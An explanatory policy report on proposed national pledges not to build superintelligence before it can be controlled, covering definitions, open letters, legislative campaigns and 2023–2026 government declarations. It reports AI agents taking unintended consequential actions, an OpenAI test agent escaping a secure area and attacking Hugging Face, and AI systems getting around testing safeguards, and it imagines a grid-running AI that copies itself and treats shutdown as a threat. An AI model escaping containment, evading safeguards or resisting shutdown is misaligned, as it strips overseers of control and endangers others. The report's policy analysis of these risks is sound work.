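# National pledges not to build superintelligence before it can be reliably controlled

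## What a national pledge on superintelligence is

A national pledge is a public declaration by a state about its own future conduct. A government can make one and begin to keep it without signing a treaty with any other government. The pledge discussed here is a promise not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before people can reliably control it. What it would forbid, and for how long, depends mostly on the meanings of "superintelligence" and "control", two terms that people who work on AI use loosely.

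### Superintelligence and what falls short of it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem, planning a military campaign or running a company. Superhuman skill at a single task does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explicitly excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person.

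Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. They add that even this system would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the limits of computation would still apply.

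A system that equals human experts in every field but surpasses them in none falls between the two bars. Genewein and colleagues grant that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they do not name it because their argument does not need a name for it. A pledge probably does need one, because a state that promised only to stay below the higher bar could build such a system without breaking its pledge.

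The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, counts as superintelligence any AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. That threshold is much easier to reach than "essentially all". Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and a promise not to build it would make no sense under that usage. Differing definitions also account for much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

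Today's models fit none of these categories neatly. They already surpass people in many respects but aren't general enough to count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues give the example that models can translate a program of half a million lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls their abilities "jagged", with strong reading, writing and mathematics but poor long-term memory. The first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many things, which makes it hard to draw a line. Models will probably surpass people task by task, and there may be no single day on which everyone agrees that they have crossed it.

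### Control, alignment and the gap between them

Control is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system, including when the system would otherwise do something else. A system that follows instructions only when it would have done the same thing anyway is not under human control.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Writers on policy often use the word more broadly. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, refers to systems "aligned with human values". A model that helps a user commit fraud is aligned in the first sense, because it does what the user intends, but not in the second, because it violates other people's values.

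Current models are well short of superintelligence but already cause problems on both counts. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament about a series of incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In each incident, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), operators gave an AI agent a task and left it alone for hours or days, and the agent took consequential steps that they had not intended.

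A superintelligent system could be aligned with its operators' aims and still be impossible to control. Imagine one that runs a country's electricity grid exactly as its operators wished on the day they switched it on. It balances supply faster than any engineer can follow. It keeps copies of itself in dozens of data centres so that no local failure can bring it down, and it treats any attempt to shut it off as a threat to the supply. This works well for years. Then the operators change their minds, or find that they asked for the wrong thing, and they can no longer make the system do anything else. Genewein and colleagues expect digital minds to have several advantages over biological ones, including speed, perfect copying and the ability to move between computers. A system could have all three without having bad aims.

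The pledge should say "controlled" rather than "aligned", because a promise that required only alignment would lapse once a system had good intentions. A properly aligned system might let its operators switch it off, since that is also something they want, but their power to stop it would depend entirely on its willingness to be stopped. If the developers got the alignment slightly wrong, they would find out when they needed to stop it. Nobody can currently promise to get it right. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which the heads of the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

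The reverse case, a model that is misaligned but under control, is much more familiar. An example is a model with bad aims and modest abilities that runs on an isolated computer its developers can unplug.

### How a pledge differs from a treaty, a law and a company promise

One alternative to a pledge is a domestic law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 more than 70 members of the two houses of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach. A law binds the people and companies within a country's reach, courts enforce it, and a government generally needs the legislature to undo it. But a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving, as Aguirre (2025) points out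 in *How to not build AGI*, which argues that such bans belong at the international level.

Burnham prefers international action too. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI, in remarks that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an accord in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such an accord could remain a political statement or become a treaty. In a treaty, states accept obligations towards one another under international law, usually after long negotiation and then ratification at home, and they can include inspections and penalties. A treaty takes effect only once enough states have agreed to it. Burnham's proposal differs from a British promise to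 forgo superintelligence, which Britain could make immediately and on its own.

Companies also make promises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, treats a model's ability to do AI research by itself as a threshold that calls for stronger safety measures. Anthropic can change this policy on its own, and the policy does not bind its competitors.

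Like the company promise, a national pledge is written by a single party. Here that party is a state, which can also pass laws, send inspectors and cut off funding, and its audience is other states. The pledge does not by itself bind private laboratories, so the state has to follow it with rules that do. A pledge has weaker standing in international law than a treaty, but it may still be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would end its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The ruling turned on France's intention to be bound, so the text of a pledge should make clear whether it is meant to be legally binding or purely political.

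States use pledges of this sort as confidence-building measures, which make a rival less afraid of a state's plans without settling the underlying dispute. Giving notice of large military exercises is a classic example. A government can issue a pledge in days, without negotiating the wording with rivals who might weaken or delay it. Other governments can then copy it. The United States promised in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and Canada made the same promise the following month.

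Aguirre, himself a campaigner against superintelligence, argues that the race makes it very difficult for any one party to stop alone, so governments must stop the companies and bind each other by agreement. If he is right, a lone pledge has a serious weakness, because it cannot keep superintelligence from being built somewhere else. The case for making one anyway has to be that it brings an international agreement closer, by giving rivals less to fear and a text to copy. Whether it would do so depends on how other governments react.

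### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

The speed of a pledge matters more because time is limited. To measure AI progress, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then works out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

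The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The AI Security Institute found a similar trend in hacking. Narayan reported that the horizon there had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were ahead of that trend.

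Both series rely on work that a computer can grade. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters because choosing what to investigate next is a large part of research.

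Whether AI can close that gap matters for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work. The most striking evidence comes from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic in October and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given such an AI-driven acceleration under a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give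 a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The second forecast is not quite a forecast of superintelligence, because it is about AI that beats top experts rather than *greatly exceeding* them. The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a pledge by the right state might cause one.

The forecasts also rely heavily on a single assessment that outsiders cannot check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted these would change their main conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that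 fully automated AI research looks much nearer than he had thought, but considers a runaway acceleration after that point "far from inevitable". Automated researchers would still need computers to run experiments, and a shortage of computing power could slow them down.

Google DeepMind reported something quite different in October, the same month as METR's visit to Anthropic. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as its first finding on the automation of AI research that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration, and as its second that AI is taking over some components of the work while humans remain involved. On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*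 (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI can help with many parts of a project before the whole project moves measurably faster. Still, basing a policy on the October finding alone would be rash.

The AI Security Institute took a position between these two in its letter to Burnham. It wrote that there is evidence that AI is accelerating development, and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage out to MPs, and Byrne (2026) transcribed it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Given this uncertainty, a government risks more by waiting for a treaty than by pledging early. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate will come too late if the AI Futures Project is right, whereas a state that pledges early gives up only something it was not about to build if Google's October finding is the better guide.

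### The decisions a drafter faces

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have made this pledge, so a drafter has no model text and must settle several questions. The pledge must define what the state promises not to build, in words that will still make sense two generations of models from now. It could end when certain conditions hold, depend on what rivals do, or be unconditional. If it can end, the drafter must decide who judges whether people have achieved control and what evidence would justify that judgment. The state also needs a way to make private companies comply, since they are the most likely builders of superintelligence. It may also have a published strategy to win an AI race, which the drafter would have to reconcile with the pledge. The drafter must then work out how to check that the state is keeping its promise and how to respond if it or a company breaks it. Finally,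 the drafter must consider what the record of earlier unilateral pledges suggests about whether rivals would trust this one, and how to answer them when they call it a trick to make them slow down.

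## Calls by scientists and campaigners since 2023

No state has made this pledge, but scientists and campaigners have published open letters and proposals that a drafter can borrow from. In March 2023 they asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. By September 2026 they were asking governments to prohibit superintelligence, with no set end date.

### From a pause to a prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any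 system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

According to Fortune (2023), the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total eventually reached 31,810. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, before the six months ended.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not require or forbid any action, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) could all sign it. Several Chinese scientists also signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of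 Sciences. A government could quote the sentence in the preamble of a pledge as evidence that the developers themselves acknowledge the danger, but it would need to take the wording of its promise from elsewhere.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the pause letter damaged the one-sentence statement that followed it. He argues that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if everyone who gives such warnings had wanted that particular pause.

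Chinese and Western scientists also worked on a joint position at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, three of the best-known computer scientists in Canada, the United States and China, agreed on several "red lines" that AI should not cross. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* summarises one of these as a restriction on systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. A system could cross that line long before it was superintelligent, so a state that adopted it would promise more than the pledge discussed here requires. The Beijing text is also some evidence that a ban on uncontrolled AI is not a purely Western idea, though the Chinese signatories did not speak for their government.

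In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI went much further with *A Narrow Path*, a plan that asked governments to pass laws and build institutions to stop anyone from creating superintelligence for 20 years. The measures included licences for developers of powerful models and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. International institutions would follow, to keep countries from defecting. Most later campaigners preferred conditions to a fixed term.

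In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

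The organisers deliberately left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. A drafter could use this almost unchanged, since it directly concerns control and does not depend on a definition of superintelligence. The deadline, the end of 2026, is less than a month away, and governments have reached no agreement on red lines. The accord that Burnham wants from the G20 would come in 2027 at the earliest. The organisers would have accepted much less than an agreement by December, such as a UN resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations.

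The closest thing to a model text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (see the section on conditional wording). A paragraph above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition sets a higher bar than the one in the institute's launch announcement, so it is the better one to copy for drafters who want that bar.

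About 32,000 people had signed the statement when thezvi wrote about it soon after its launch. The statement's site later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 on its page of open letters. The range of signatories is more impressive than their number. Hardin lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the sentence on extinction but did not sign this statement at its launch.

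The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 addresses AI more broadly. The Future of Life Institute describes a choice between AI that replaces people in ever more roles, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and trustworthy AI that strengthens people and their communities. Conservative, progressive and civil society groups backed the declaration as a set of shared principles. It could help a government explain a pledge to voters who worry more about their jobs than about extinction.

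The request had become blunt by September 2026, when Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* in *Time*. Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

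| Text | Who should act | What they should stop | For how long | Who signed or wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories, then governments if laboratories refuse | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 people, including Musk and Wozniak |
| Sentence on extinction risk, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific | No term | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories |
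| Beijing statement of the International Dialogues, March 2024 | Mainly governments and developers | AI that crosses red lines, such as replication without oversight | No term | Chinese and Western scientists |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Governments | Development of superintelligence | 20 years | ControlAI |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments, by agreement before 2027 | Uses and behaviours still to be chosen | No term | 300+ prominent people and 90+ organisations |
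| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not stated, in practice governments | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Tens of thousands of people, including Bengio, Bannon and Rice |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Companies and institutions that deploy AI | Replacement of people in ever more roles | Standing principles | Conservative, progressive and civil society groups |
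| Miotti's article, September 2026 | Governments | Development of superintelligence | No end date in its headline demand | The founder of ControlAI |

The later texts would have restricted companies less at the time than the pause letter, even though the word "prohibition" sounds harsher. A pause in 2023 would have halted the next generation of models at once, whereas, as thezvi pointed out, a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 would have left nearly all current work alone. The pause letter had already proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. But laboratories might plausibly have restrained themselves for six months, while nobody expects competing companies to hold back for 20 years, or until scientists agree, unless a government makes them.

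Anyone drafting a national pledge would have to adapt these texts, because campaigners can call for a prohibition without saying who will impose it, while a pledge has to say what the government itself will do.

### Reasons for signing and objections

Most signatories of the October 2025 statement gave some version of the same reason, that developers are trying to build something they do not know how to control. Hardin quotes Bengio as saying that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that scientists must first learn to design systems that cannot harm people through misalignment or misuse. Bengio also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, said that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

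Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no government gains from AI it cannot control (Browne, 2026). This is true of governments that believe superintelligence cannot be controlled, but a government that expects to control its own, and doubts only its rivals' ability to control theirs, has much less reason to agree.

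Critics have complained about vague terms since 2023, when they pointed out that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good proxy for the model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold of compute, though the institute did not name one.

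Dean Ball, who had recently advised the White House on AI policy, raised a similar objection to the 2025 statement. According to thezvi, Ball thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. Tegmark's comparison is a fair defence of a petition, whose purpose is to show that many people want something, but it does not help the drafter of a pledge, who must define its terms, as legislators eventually had to set an age limit for child labour.

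The second common objection is that a ban would be unenforceable, or would let rivals pull ahead. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but that answer no longer applied once the time limit was dropped. By 2025, Ball was arguing that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that such coordination would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him. One reply was that states already ban unsafe technologies without creating any such body. The writer Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing, and argued that people can establish that they share a goal before they decide how to reach it.

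The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a more concrete answer, proposing a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The call also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, a worse example than it suggests, because that convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

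Critics also worry about lost benefits. Ball was particularly concerned about the requirement to show safety first, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The signatories usually reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Hardin describes their alternative as controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". That may be right about the next few years, but nobody knows which cures or inventions would require superintelligence. The safer argument is that a conditional ban only postpones the benefits.

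thezvi added that the people who objected most loudly also expected superintelligence to be many years away, in which case a ban would barely affect them. This was a better argument in October 2025 than it is now. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a ban could start to constrain the leading companies quite soon, and a government should expect them to resist it accordingly.

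A commenter on the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. Probably few had before people started using them. But the inventors of the mobile phone did not think it might wipe out humanity, and Russell bases his defence of the statement on this difference. In Hardin he describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense", given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction.

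### The campaign among legislators

ControlAI has taken the demand directly to legislators. According to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and has the support of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers. The number of British supporters passed 100 in December 2025, California Insider reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It was 125 on 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and ControlAI still gave it as "over 125" in August.

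Those 125 supporters came from just over 160 meetings. That rate is high, even considering that lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably already sympathetic. Of the 125, 93 sit at Westminster, where they make up well under a tenth of the two houses. The other 32 belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which could not make a British pledge.

Not all of the supporters have endorsed a ban. In Britain, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it requests "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Supporters of the Canadian version, which has the same title, want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence.

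Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the British campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that leading companies were racing towards a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and said that success for her would include serious investment in British AI. Her aims are compatible if the investment funds only systems short of superintelligence, though some campaigners would find them hard to reconcile. A pledge that states this limit may attract legislators who would reject a general slowdown.

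The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers urging Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill is a better measure of support for an actual ban. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. US Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban.

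Sobel's bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence, whereas the October 2025 statement covers only development. Whatever happens to the bill, this difference matters to anyone drafting a pledge, because a state that promised only not to develop superintelligence could still buy one from abroad and run it.

On 19 November the House of Commons held its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported beforehand that Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, would ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" and to lead international cooperation through the G20. The phrase "runaway machine intelligence" may appeal to people who have never heard of superintelligence, but a court would find it even harder to apply.

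## What governments have promised so far

Campaigners asked for a prohibition, but governments signed declarations about testing, incident reports and human control. None of these declarations commits a state to forgo building any AI system. They are still useful to anyone drafting a pledge, who can reuse wording that heads of government have already accepted and see how far those leaders were willing to go.

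### Bletchley and Seoul

At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to write their own policies, but they accepted no limit on what anyone might build. The United States and China both signed, though neither has signed the multilateral declarations of autumn 2026.

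At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This is closer to a pledge on superintelligence than anything a government has signed, because it specifies what must not happen, who must refrain and when they may go ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has kept the risk below them. The ministers in Seoul agreed only to work on shared thresholds for their countries.

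### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the next attempt, on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long. Its signatories mention AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agent had done to Hugging Face that summer. Their central statement is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

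Taken literally, that sentence rules out any superintelligence that people cannot control, but the signatories did not draw this conclusion. Instead, they asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses stated capability thresholds.

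None of this commits a signatory to any specific action. A company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors, so the first request would require a law, and no signatory promised to pass one. Testing before deployment would also come too late for a system that is already dangerous while its developer is training it or using it internally. Under the third request, crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting rather than the halt that a pledge would require. A government could turn the Call into a pledge by adding one sentence promising not to build, fund or permit any superintelligence that fails the test of human control.

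Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. On 24 September, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reported 22 countries. The Call was open to more leaders, so the list may have grown, or Aguirre may have counted names rather than countries.

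Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the signatories included no country that hosts a developer of the most capable AI models. Two signatories have AI developers, Canada with Cohere and the United Arab Emirates with its state-backed laboratories, but none of these developers is among the leaders.

The signatories have some power over the companies trying to build superintelligence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Commission can enforce rules across one of the world's largest markets. Many of the others, such as Iceland and Moldova, were not about to build superintelligence and would have given up almost nothing by promising not to. They did not make that promise either, perhaps because nobody presented them with such a text.

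Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted every country to go further immediately. He asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and for licences to be required before both development and release. He also wanted executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and companies that fail basic safety requirements to be excluded. The licence before development comes closest to the pledge because it would apply before the system exists.

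### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks after the Call, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn. Four civil society groups backed the text, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

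The list changed almost at once. The version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, bringing the number of governments to nine. It no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore signed without their government, and Britain signed without Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. France and Mistral both signed, but Mistral's models are less capable than the leading ones.

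Governments, researchers and developers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It is meant to cover loss of control and misuse, such as hacking and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare evaluations.

They also committed to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. This is the strongest passage in the declaration, but it applies only to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so there is nothing to comply with in a country that has none.

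Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, a period the Call's testing request does not cover. The promise applies only to operations "within their control". That limit is reasonable for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot shut down other people's copies. But a pledge should not copy the phrase because, read literally, it also excuses a developer whose model has escaped, which is when a shutdown matters most.

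The passage on incident reports is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no requirements for which incidents must be reported, to whom, or by when. Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Those channels could also help expose violations of a pledge, because an employee may well be the first person outside the boardroom to learn that a company is breaking it.

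Official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ in wording. The copies published by the Dutch government and the Élysée include verification among the areas that urgently need results. In the Canadian Prime Minister's copy, the list ends with risk management and omits verification. Mentioning verification creates no duty, but a government that wanted to cite the Call as a precedent for inspections would need to use a copy that includes it.

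The French Center for AI Safety, which had helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* a year earlier, complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk, though ministers had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to work on them.

### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two countries that matter most for superintelligence, discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. When they met again in Washington in late September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

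The Chinese and American governments both published accounts of their September summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for "AI incidents". The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it includes the same dialogue and channel but calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents".

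The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, but the Chinese ministry's account uses "AI" throughout. A Chinese reader might therefore take an American statement about "super intelligence" to mean something much narrower than its author intended. Any text meant for both countries needs a definition that does not depend on the label.

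The incident channel is the most practical result of the summit, and people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating. Under a pledge not to build superintelligence, either government could use the channel to ask about a suspicious project before accusing the other of a breach, though neither has proposed this.

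Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. He may have meant AI in general, given his usual vocabulary, so the remark is weak evidence that they discussed the kind of system a pledge would forbid. They still disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported.

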